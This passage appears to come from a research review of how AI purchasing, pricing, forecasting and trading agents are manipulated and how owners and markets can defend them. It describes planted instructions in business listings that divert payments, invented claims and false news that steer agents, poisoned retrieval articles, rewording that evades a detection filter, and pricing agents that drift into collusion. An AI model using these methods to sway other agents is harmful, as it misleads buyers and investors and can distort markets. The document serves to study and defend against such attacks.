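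A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues on the same project lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same general findings about position, badges and descriptions, but gives no effect sizes.

### What a claim is worth in money

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a one-sentence claim was worth to purchasing agents. They gave the agents pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the claim to one product in each pair. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how strong the claim is. Counting only how often the claim wins a sale can miss this.

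| Model | Over 100,000 customers chose it | Experts recommend it | Only a few left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less |

With GPT-4o, headphones with the claim about 100,000 customers would sell as readily at about $121 as an identical pair without it at $100. The agent gave more weight to relevant claims. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from suitable experts was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from audio experts.

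Some of the influence came from wording alone. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The difference in wording did not change what Llama-3.3-70B would pay.

The percentages depend partly on how much price affects a model's choices. Claude Sonnet almost never bought the more expensive of two identical products, so even an appealing claim could offset only a small price difference. Amazon's small Nova Micro model often ignored price and kept choosing products with strong sales claims even when they cost more than twice as much as competing products.

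### First offers and false claims

A purchasing agent that can negotiate has another weakness. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market where AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant that offered particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price. It searched, exchanged messages with restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. A second version replaced the restaurants with contractors.

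Across the models tested, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The bias was weakest in GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer in some conditions.

Accepting the first offer costs the buyer nothing if later offers are no better. But an agent that pays at once can't find out whether a later offer is cheaper. Sellers therefore have more to gain from replying quickly than from cutting their prices, and they can exploit this without saying anything false.

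The order of the search results mattered much less in this market. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. GPT-4.1's tendency to choose products near the top of a shopping page evidently doesn't carry over to every setting, perhaps because agents here could question the businesses before choosing.

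Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses sent early offers, which the agents then accepted. An outsider might be able to do similar damage by flooding a marketplace with listings, though the experiment didn't test that.

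The researchers tested how purchasing agents responded to businesses whose descriptions contained invented awards, invented claims of popularity, scare stories about rivals or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. With these three models, planted instructions often diverted all payments to the manipulative business, and the invented awards and popularity also swayed the two small models.

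The strong models may have resisted partly because of the task. Each agent had a list of dishes and amenities and had to find the lowest price, so an award was irrelevant to the right answer. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, the false news was relevant to the decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its order almost half the time.

An agent relies more on reputation when it has less information. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), five models chose between two products with no price shown and picked the one from a favoured source 69% to 96% of the time. Showing the same acceptable price for both products lowered this rate in every model, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but it stayed above 90% for Qwen3.5-27B.

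Search assistants in public use can also be steered this way. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially written web pages made such assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers' pages used the technique, the assistants recommended every product less often. Each seller therefore had a reason to use it, although all of them would have done better if none had. The experiment does not show how often real sellers try this. Writing content so that AI systems will recommend it is already known as generative engine optimisation, and much of it may be as honest as ordinary marketing.

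### From five percentage points to 5,000 orders

Suppose five sellers share 100,000 purchases equally. One of them changes its description, and every agent's chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 25%. It can expect 25,000 orders instead of 20,000, and each rival loses 1,250 if they share the loss equally. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation of the seller's orders is only about 137, so its gain will almost certainly be close to 5,000.

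A single buyer would probably never notice the change. A company that makes 20 of these purchases would, on average, buy from the seller five times instead of four. To detect the change reliably, an auditor would need about 1,100 purchases with the old description and 1,100 with the new one.

A gain of five points is similar to the average effect of rewritten descriptions on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But only one seller changed its description in those experiments. If all five sellers did, the gains might largely cancel out.

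The market effect also depends on which models the buyers use:

extra orders = N × Σ_k m_k d_k

The seller gains N Σ m_k d_k orders, where N is the number of purchases, m_k is the share made by agents running on model k, and d_k is the rise in that model's chance of choosing the seller. Suppose N is 100,000 and the seller's description raises that chance by 20 percentage points on one model and not at all on the others. If agents running on that model make a quarter of the purchases, the seller gains 5,000 orders. If they make 80%, the seller gains 16,000 and still has to tailor its description to only one model.

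The market for agents is already fairly concentrated. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the agents it covered relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Models within a family can still behave differently.

Monoculture can also make demand less predictable. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products between trials, so their percentages are averages over many page layouts. If 100,000 agents on one model all saw the same layout, they might nearly all buy the same product. An average gain of five points could therefore mean no gain in most layouts and a very large increase in orders in a few. Their agents tended to concentrate on a few products and ignore others entirely, and updating a model could change the sellers' market shares. When one model serves most buyers, an update could shift most of the demand at once.

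Human approval may not undo the bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people made the final choice of eBook themselves. Persuasion by a conversational AI still substantially increased how often they chose eBooks that the researchers had picked at random as sponsored.

### When everyone reads the same sign of availability

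Extra orders harm buyers more when the seller can't fill them. Suppose 1,000 agents each need to send a parcel tomorrow, and ten couriers can carry 120 parcels each. If the agents spread out evenly, every parcel goes out tomorrow. If a shared booking feed falsely shows nine couriers as full, all 1,000 agents book the tenth, and 880 parcels wait while the other nine couriers stand idle. The tenth courier carries only 20 more parcels than it would have with an even split, so it profits much more from the fraud if it can raise its price as the queue grows.

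The shopping tests provide little evidence about this kind of deception. Agents in those tests barely responded to a sentence about low stock, but a claim about availability can rule a seller out. For example, an agent that needs a part by Friday has to reject any supplier that appears unable to deliver by then, however good its reviews.

A manipulator can also fake congestion to keep others away. In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones running Google Maps along quiet streets. His video shows the map marking the streets red, as if traffic had nearly stopped. The phones' locations were real, but the phones were in one handcart rather than 99 cars. The main evidence is Weckert's own video and account, which show the change on the map but don't measure how many drivers took another route.

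Suppose each of two roads takes 20 minutes to drive, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If 2,000 drivers split evenly, everyone's journey takes 30 minutes. If the map shows a false jam on one road and this sends 90% of them to the other, those 1,800 drivers take 38 minutes and the remaining 200 take 22. The average rises to 36.4 minutes, while a manipulator on the emptier road saves eight minutes. The real jam should then appear on the map and draw some drivers back, unless the false one keeps them away.

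### Sharing a limited resource without a manipulator

Language-model agents can overcrowd a resource even when their information is accurate. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents decide repeatedly whether to request one unit of a limited resource. The agents couldn't communicate, but they knew the group's size, the capacity and how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there wasn't. Otherwise, it lost a point.

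With four agents and two units, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for more than was available in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, this would have happened in 31.25% of rounds.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An agent gains by requesting if at most one of the other three does, and gains by holding back only if all three request. If each agent requests independently with probability p, those two chances are equal when

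(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This gives p ≈ 0.65 and an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent players who cared only about their own score. The larger models did worse, but their runs also differed in the assigned personalities and the amount of added randomness, so size may not be the reason.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents overload the resource because they reason alike and move together. A simpler explanation, that the agents requested it too often, fits their data at least as well. In groups of three competing for one unit, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, and those told to follow trends did so in 81%. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each had made requests at random one-third of the time. Yet the agents' choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated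 in all of these groups. An owner's instructions can therefore cause overload even if the agents don't act in step.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven very small models. More sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when there was room for more. The paper concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical, cheap software. The experiment doesn't support that advice. Under scarcity, the best results came from agents that used no language model and chose independently at random, with the probability set to match the capacity. Identical models that learned from experience did worst.

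Both experiments are tiny compared with a real market, and neither included false information. But they suggest that agents may not spread out sensibly after a false signal has drawn them to the same place.

### Corporate purchasing

There is little direct evidence on how corporate purchasing agents behave. The tests of badges, descriptions and first offers all involved consumer goods and services. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists business procurement among the markets that suit AI agents, because an agent can compare far more suppliers than a person has time to. This argument concerns where companies might use agents and provides no evidence of how those agents behave.

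Two simulations capture parts of procurement that a shopping page leaves out, but neither was designed to test what happens when an outsider doctors shared information. *Business Arena* (2026) gives agents 965 offers from 831 suppliers, and they have to narrow the list, check suppliers' reliability and remember who delivered. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses 2,160 supply-chain negotiations to study how a company's choice of model and instructions affects the deals it gets.

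The most relevant results come from *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models ran simulated businesses and some suppliers were fraudulent. Every model paid some of the fraudulent suppliers. The models approached these suppliers in about the same proportion as they appeared in the list, so they did little screening at the search stage. They differed in how often they then placed an order. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 4.0% of its approaches to fraudulent suppliers, and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7%. These figures are based on only a few orders, and for most models the share of money lost varied widely between runs.

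A supplier that cheats one buyer is also a different problem from a false rating that steers hundreds of buyers. Companies often buy only from approved suppliers, sign long contracts and require a person to approve large orders, all of which would make a fake badge less effective. But a company that places a few large orders a year has little chance to learn from its mistakes, and many companies may rely on the same supplier-rating service. Testing the valve example would require many companies' agents to read the same doctored rating and order from suppliers with limited stock.

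## Defences inside the agent and its information supply

To stop the doctored rating, the valve buyers' agents could have filtered out its text, checked where it came from, weighed it against other evidence, or limited how many valves they ordered because of it. Most tests of such defences involve trading, forecasting or pricing agents.

### Filtering the text

The simplest defence is a filter that checks each item before the agent reads it and blocks whatever looks false. But as Wang and Saxena point out in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false report can have exactly the same form as a true one. A filter that blocks 80% of such false reports will therefore also block about 80% of the true reports that share their form.

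The argument doesn't cover a filter that can also compare the item with other reports or the agent's own market data. It also depends on how closely fakes resemble real news in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, collected 1,826 paragraphs of financial news and had GPT-4.1 alter each one slightly, for example by turning a rise into a fall. Fourteen models then classified single paragraphs as original or altered. The best was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and worked examples raised the best score only to 56.7%. When the models saw the original beside the altered version, they correctly named the type of change 85% to 97% of the time, but that task is easier because they didn't have to detect whether anything had changed.

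Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, did far better, training models to spot false financial claims without outside evidence and reaching 96.3% accuracy on a private test set. But if the false claims in the training and test sets were produced the same way, the models may have learned to recognise traces of that method, which false claims produced another way might not contain.

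Even a filter with 96% accuracy is hard to use on a live feed. If one item in 1,000 is false, 100,000 items will include 100 false ones. A filter that is right about 96% of false items and 96% of true ones would catch 96 of those 100, but it would also block 3,996 true reports.

Filters can also fail when the fakes change. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted false articles among 17.4 million real ones that AI forecasters searched to answer 500 questions about world events. The forecasters ran on small open models, much weaker than today's best. For one model, five articles supporting "yes" moved 74% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five balanced articles moved 30% of them above 50%, so the false content explains only part of the change.

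Lu and Zhang then added a filter that measured how predictable each article's wording was, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than journalism. The filter removed every planted article at a threshold that also removed 5% of genuine news. When they generated the planted articles with more varied wording, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest still changed 67% of the forecasts.

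Lee and Park tested a blunter defence on pricing agents. Their software tidied some of the price formats and deleted every line labelled as a market signal, including the sentence about weakening demand that had wiped out most of the agents' profits. The table uses the same index as before, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the highest joint profit.

| Model | No false commentary | False commentary | False commentary, input cleaned |
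|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 |

GPT-4o's remaining gap is probably mostly variation between runs, because the cleaned input was almost identical to the input without commentary.

The software found the sentence by its label, so it would have missed the same sentence without one. Cleaning also deletes true commentary. That did no harm here because the agents had the exact demand formula, but a real seller without market reports might not learn that demand was falling until its own sales fell.

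### Checking the source

An agent that can't judge a claim may still be able to judge its source, but checking the publisher's name isn't enough. Lu and Zhang restricted a forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in the collection. Planted articles from obscure sites then changed 14% of forecasts, about as many as changed in a rerun with nothing planted. The same articles changed 77% when they carried the names of approved publishers.

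Planted articles moved the forecaster's predictions by about 21 percentage points, whether the articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an unknown site. Wang and Saxena's trading agent did respond to a named authority, but the name was part of the claim itself. In both cases, software outside the model has to do the checking.

A genuine account can also carry a false report. The four hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed in their companion paper had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking only the source label would probably not have caught any of them.

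A digital signature is much harder to fake than a label. The issuer, such as a company or a regulator, uses a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone can then use a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims the issuer has signed, such as a filing in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's EDGAR database. This could have stopped the fake Emulex press release, since Emulex hadn't issued it.

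But a signature only proves who issued a statement, so it gives no protection against a company that lies about its own accounts. An agent that strictly required signatures would also ignore a newspaper's true report of fraud, because the company involved is unlikely to sign it. Wang and Saxena didn't test the idea and say the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet.

Corroboration means waiting until other sources confirm a report, and it works only if those sources are independent. Suppose an agent gives a report a 10% chance of being true, and each feed carries 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones. Each independent feed that carries the report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. One feed raises the probability to 33%, two raise it to 69%, and five raise it to 99.5%. If four of the five merely copied the first, the agent has only one independent source, and the probability is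 still 33%.

In the companion paper's simulated market, Wang and Saxena tested a rule that agents could act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. With 400 agents, the rule cut the average fall after a false headline from about 9.6% to 0.1%. It worked because the simulation gave the false headline no second source.

In the more useful test, corroboration failed for some of the agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the first. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800, the price fell that far in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In both cases, about 200 agents still acted on the headline, enough to crash a market of that size. Protecting three-quarters of the agents therefore achieved little, because the size of the fall depends on how many remain unprotected.

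Counting articles instead of sources is risky for the same reason. Lu and Zhang had a forecaster make a separate forecast from each article it kept, plus one with no article, and take the median. One planted article then changed only 18% of the final forecasts, but five changed 52%, because they supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts behind each median. The method also made the forecaster more accurate when nobody interfered, so it may be worth using anyway.

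Keeping only the most relevant articles made the forecaster easier to mislead, although it was more accurate when there was no attack. The planted articles scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because Lu and Zhang had generated them to fit the question. A forecaster that kept at most five articles had 3.7 planted ones, while one that kept up to ten had 4.1.

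None of the 15 published trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed both verifies where news came from and checks it against another source.

### Deciding in a team

Many trading systems split the decision among several agents. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave the same false items to a single agent and to three kinds of team. They used eight stocks and one item for each of five techniques. The table shows how often the final order changed.

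| Who decides | All five techniques | False statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 100% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% | 12% |
| Three separate analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader | 9% | 12% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then a trader | 74% | 100% |

The three separate analysts covered the company's finances, its price indicators and market sentiment. The aggregator compared the false claim with the other assessments and passed on a hedged summary, and the trader usually declined to act on it. In the debate, the analysts read and repeated one another's views until all three seemed to have found the claim. The trader then acted on their agreement, even though the claim came from one planted item.

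A team that rarely trades would also score well, so Wang and Saxena compared each team's decisions with those it made on a clean feed. The aggregator team's figure barely moved, at 9.5%, and the debating team's rose to 83.5%. But only one of the eight stocks led to a trade on a clean feed, and the test included no genuine breaking news. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the aggregator hedges every surprising claim and would ignore a true report of an arrest as readily as an invented one.

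Other studies agree that structure matters but disagree on which structure is safest. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed hostile social media posts to agents trading Apple shares in November 2021. When three-quarters of the posts were hostile, a single agent on GPT-4o-mini earned 5.4 percentage points less over the month than it did without hostile posts, and a team with one coordinator earned 4.4 points less. With Qwen2.5-7B, the drop was larger for the team (6.1 points) than for the single agent (4.7), so adding agents isn't reliable protection.

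Two redesigned teams lost 1.3 points or less on both models. In one, one coordinator argued for buying, another argued for selling, and a third combined their arguments. In the other, three coordinators each concentrated on a different pair of the three channels (company finances, news and social media), and a fourth gave less weight to whichever view differed from the other two. One coordinator's pair left out social media, so its forecasts hardly moved. This only works if the other channels are clean, as they were here. The study also covers only one stock in one month, and in a falling market the hostile posts might have saved the agents money.

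*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* tested four team structures on four stocks and Bitcoin in early 2026. False articles replaced a tenth of those a news analyst read, while two other analysts read prices and social media. The table shows how often the team switched to the trade the attacker wanted.

| How the team combines three reports | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
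| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| One central agent | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Each analyst passes its report to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |

On GPT-4.1, voting blocked nearly all the false reports meant to cause a sale but let through almost half of those meant to cause a purchase. On 44.6% of the days when buying would have changed the team's decision, at least one other analyst already favoured it, so one misled analyst could complete a majority of two. Voting protects a team only when the unaffected analysts agree with one another. Revision worked well on GPT-4.1 but badly on Qwen3, apparently because the Qwen3 analysts spread the false report instead of correcting it, as in Wang and Saxena's debates. The results in the last column are the least certain because Qwen3 already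 bought on most days, so there were few decisions to change.

### Limiting the action

Limiting the size of an agent's actions can reduce the damage even when the agent treats a false report as true. Wang and Saxena's agent placed $16,000 of orders after a false item. If software outside the model limited the orders based on one unverified report to 5% of the account's $20,000 buying power, that amount would fall to $1,000. Across 10,000 accounts, the total would fall from $160 million to $10 million.

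If each unverified report can trigger at most $1,000 of trades, sixteen false reports could still move $16,000, so the limit has to cover all unverified reports over some period. The limit also costs money when the news is true. An agent holding $16,000 of a company's shares could sell only $1,000 of them immediately, and would lose $1,500 on the rest if the price then fell 10%. Wang and Saxena propose such a limit, along with requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, but haven't measured how well either works. They expect firms to adopt these limits early because the limits require few changes to existing systems. None of the seven trading systems whose code they examined enforces a position limit or a loss limit outside the model.

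The companion paper tested a loss limit that made each simulated agent stop trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. With 400 agents, the limit reduced the average price fall after a false headline from about 9.6% to 3.6%, because the first sales pushed other agents past the limit before they could sell. The price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of runs, since the limit can't stop agents that sell before they have lost anything.

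A loss limit that many agents share should freeze their trading rather than sell their holdings. When Wang and Saxena replaced such a limit with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. This is the runaway selling that occurs when κ reaches 1.

Pricing agents need limits on prices instead. Lee and Park required the targeted agent to charge between $1.00, its cost, and $2.50, and to change its price by no more than 15% per round. They put these rules in its instructions and enforced them in software. With false commentary about weak demand, the index rose only from −1.95 to −1.52 for GPT-4o-mini and from −1.88 to −1.60 for GPT-4o. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from −0.41 to −1.09, which cut the market's profit by more than two-fifths.

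The bounds were too loose to prevent this. They allowed a firm to charge exactly its cost and earn nothing, and an agent that cut its price by 15% a round could get from $1.92 to about $1.00 in four rounds. A floor of $1.40 would keep the index at about −0.28 if both firms charged that price, but it would also stop a seller from responding fully to a real fall in costs. Lee and Park didn't test the instructions and the software separately, so it isn't clear why Haiku did worse. Mentioning the $1.00 floor may have led Haiku to set prices closer to it.

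The bounds are meant to protect a seller from manipulation, but they can also help sellers keep prices high. With no false commentary, they raised the index for the small model Qwen-7B from well below zero to +0.84, close to the highest joint profit.

### False alarms, delay and the rest of the market

A defence can cut the attack success rate to zero by blocking all news, so Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate, the share of genuine news that a defence wrongly interferes with. Suppose an agent receives 200 true urgent reports and two false ones a year, and would act on 62% of false reports if undefended. Filter A cuts that to 10%, preventing about one bad trade a year, but blocks 20% of the true reports, or 40 a year. Filter B cuts it only to 30%, preventing about 0.6 bad trades a year, but blocks only 1% of the true reports, or two a year. Most owners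 would prefer B, although A has the lower attack success rate.

Such a test should include genuine urgent reports that look like the fakes, because a defence that never interferes with routine commentary may still block every report of a real arrest. The test should also let the attacker adapt, since the filter for predictable wording looked perfect until Lu and Zhang changed the wording.

Delay can also cost money. TradingAgents, a widely used team-based design, took about 240 seconds per decision in Wang and Saxena's measurements. During the Associated Press hoax of 2013, an agent that slow could have missed the market's low and still acted just before the denial, so even a slow agent needs to check reports. Whether it should wait for a check depends on how credible the report is. If waiting costs an owner $500 when bad news is true and saves $100 when it is false, waiting saves money on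 average only when the chance that the report is true is below one in six.

A defence that works for one owner may do little for everyone else. Lee and Park's price floor applied only to the targeted firm, and a competitor without one could still sell below cost. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, corroborating news stopped agents from acting on the false headline but had no effect when somebody actually sold a large block of shares. That sale alone lowered the price by 2.6%. With 400 agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the price fell by 6.7% whether or not they checked their news, because they were reacting to a real fall.

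## Defences at the level of the market, and who is responsible

An owner can check the news its agent reads and limit the orders the agent places, but can't see that 10,000 other agents are about to place the same order. A broker sees only its own customers' trades. An exchange sees the orders that reach it, but often can't tell which come from AI agents. In the valve example, only the marketplace could notice that one supplier had far more orders than it could fill.

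### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when prices or order flow pass a set limit. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and did so four times in March 2020. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most of the day are 5% either side of the recent average price for the largest companies and 10% for most others. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

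A trading pause interrupts the cycle in which falling prices cause more selling, and gives people time to check whether the news is true. But it starts only after a large price move. The fake White House tweet of 2013 lowered the market by about 1%, far less than the 7% needed to trigger a pause. The average fall of 9.6% in Wang and Saxena's thinly traded simulated market could also just fit inside a 10% band without triggering one.

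Traders also react to the rule itself. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth trading day, prices hit the first limit within a quarter of an hour and the second about a minute after trading resumed, as investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

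Economists call this rush the magnet effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the US Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) warns that AI traders could learn to strengthen the effect, trigger a halt to freeze out rivals, or take positions that profit when trading restarts. A manipulator who profits from a halt would then only need to push the price to the limit.

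### Making agents sell at different times

Other rules are meant to prevent the rush, for example by staggering execution. Suppose a false report leads 10,000 agents to sell $16,000 of shares each, or $160 million in total. If each has to spread its sale evenly over five days, they sell only $32 million on the first day. If the company denies the report that evening, the agents can cancel the remaining $128 million.

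Another defence is to vary the thresholds at which agents reduce risk. If 1,000 agents all cut their holdings when a client has lost 15%, they may all sell at once. If their thresholds range evenly from 10% to 20%, each extra percentage point of loss causes only about 100 of them to sell.

A participation limit directly restricts agents' combined orders. When these exceed, say, 20% of a day's normal trading, the limit holds them to 10% until the pressure passes.

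Kohli tested these remedies in the simulated market of 20 large American shares, with agents holding 5% of the market. The table measures extreme selling as before, using a five-day fall so large that the agents' own trading causes a worse one only 1% of the time. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly risk-adjusted return after costs.

| Remedy | Change in extreme selling | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
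|---|---|---|
| Spread each trade over 5 days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | −36% | +0.54 |
| Vary risk thresholds and risk models | −52% | −0.02 |
| Limit agents to 10% of volume once they pass 20% | −35% | 0.00 |
| Five-day spread, varied thresholds and the limit together | −63% | +0.36 |
| Divide clients equally among ten model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |

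The combination cut extreme selling by between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, such as a less liquid market or risk rules for every agent. Its benefit to clients is much less certain, with estimates from those runs ranging from a loss of 1.03 points a year to a gain of 2.73, none distinguishable from zero. Kohli's claim that the combination has no measurable cost is fair, but the results don't show that clients would gain.

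Dividing clients among ten providers did not reduce market-wide selling because it left the shared risk rules in place. Random noise backfired because it made agents trade more than 11 times their portfolios' value each year, compared with about once in normal conditions.

The right remedy depends on the rule that makes agents sell. When every agent cut its holdings in response to volatility, varying the thresholds reduced extreme selling by 65%, and slowing execution reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold after a large loss, slowing execution reduced extreme selling by 34%. Varying the thresholds had no clear effect in that case; clients' losses already differed because some held more shares than others.

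The participation limit works best as a backstop. A stricter version, which started at 10% of volume and then held agents to 5%, cut extreme selling by 59% by itself, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. When the looser limit was combined with staggered trades and varied thresholds, it applied on only 0.7% of days, because the other two measures had already removed most of the pressure.

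The combination also helped against false information. When a false pessimistic signal reached agents on every provider's model, the market fell by 0.64% instead of 1.22%. In the replay of 2020, the agents deepened the fall by 2.5 percentage points instead of 8.6.

These are mostly tests of sell-offs, and a manipulator may not want to cause one. The combination reduced extreme moves in single shares, where a false report about one company would do its damage, by only 33%. It does not address a pile-up of orders at one supplier, which would need a different rule, such as having the marketplace stop taking orders once the supplier reaches capacity.

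A broker might also resist adopting the remedies alone. If its competitors' agents spread their sales over five days, a broker whose agents sell at once can get its customers out first. Clients with the same tolerance for risk would also have different thresholds, so some would sell just before a recovery while others held. Both problems are reasons for a common rule that brokers can cite.

### Measuring the total without exposing clients

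A participation limit needs an up-to-date total across brokers, but no broker wants to show its customers' trades to competitors. Kohli proposes that brokers share only sums. Each broker divides each client's net trade by that client's usual trade size, trims extreme values and adds up the results. A cryptographic method then combines the brokers' sums so the supervisor sees only the market-wide total, plus a little random noise that hides any one client's contribution.

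That total is enough to estimate the effective number of independent decision-makers. If S is the daily total for N clients, then

N_eff = N² / (average of S²)

With a million independent clients, buying and selling largely cancel, and S is typically about 1,000 in either direction. If they behave like two independent investors, S is typically about 707,000. The noise hardly matters next to a difference that large. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the median error was 0.2%.

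Noise causes more trouble when the total controls a participation limit. At the same privacy setting, noise made the limit apply on an extra 23.4% of days and weakened its reduction in extreme selling from 41% to 24%. With ten million clients, the noisy limit worked as well as the exact one.

Kohli also proposes a warning index:

F = Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here Y measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, s is the standard deviation of agents' combined daily trades as a share of normal volume, and κ is the feedback from falling prices to further sales. If the agents' combined trades become four times as variable, the index doubles. For each of 240 varied simulated economies, Kohli calculated the index from the first half of the simulation and used it to forecast extreme selling in the second half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56%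 of the differences in extreme selling, compared with 23% for agents' share of the market and none for the concentration of model providers.

A supervisor who watched only ordinary volatility would have had almost no warning, because it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Even with an accurate total, a supervisor can't tell whether agents are selling because of a hoax or a real fraud, so somebody still has to check the news.

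### Rules for pricing agents

Market rules can also affect prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-firm experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each version of the instructions 21 times. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions stressed profitability, and in 29% when they mentioned the gains from undercutting. Garra then tried three remedies: a warning in the agents' instructions, expected damages that reduced their profits, and a new seller that set prices at random.

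The warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Expected damages brought prices close to that level and removed the clear difference between the two sets of instructions. The random seller lowered prices the most, to below the competitive level for a market that included it.

Damages can deter overcharging by making it unprofitable. Suppose the authorities catch one overcharge in three and make the firm pay three times the amount, so that the expected penalty equals the overcharge. In the standard market, a firm that charges 1.92 instead of 1.47 gains 0.45 per sale but expects to lose the same amount in damages. Its expected profit stays at 0.47 per sale, but its share of customers falls from 47% to 37% when both firms raise their prices, so it earns less overall. A fixed fine is weaker because it is the same at a price of 1.60 as at 1.92, so a firm that already risks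 the fine has no reason to moderate its price.

*Institutional AI* (2026) also found that penalties worked better than written bans in markets where agents chose how much to produce. A ban on collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference, but a public rulebook with automatic penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

These rules respond to high prices, which leaves a gap when the problem is an outsider. The doctored commentary in Lee and Park's experiments mostly pushed prices down, and a penalty for overcharging doesn't apply to a firm that sells below cost. A real authority also doesn't know the competitive price exactly, so it could fine sellers for passing on higher costs.

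### What supervisors are considering

The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was testing for herding among AI trading agents, and it denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests use simulations built with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

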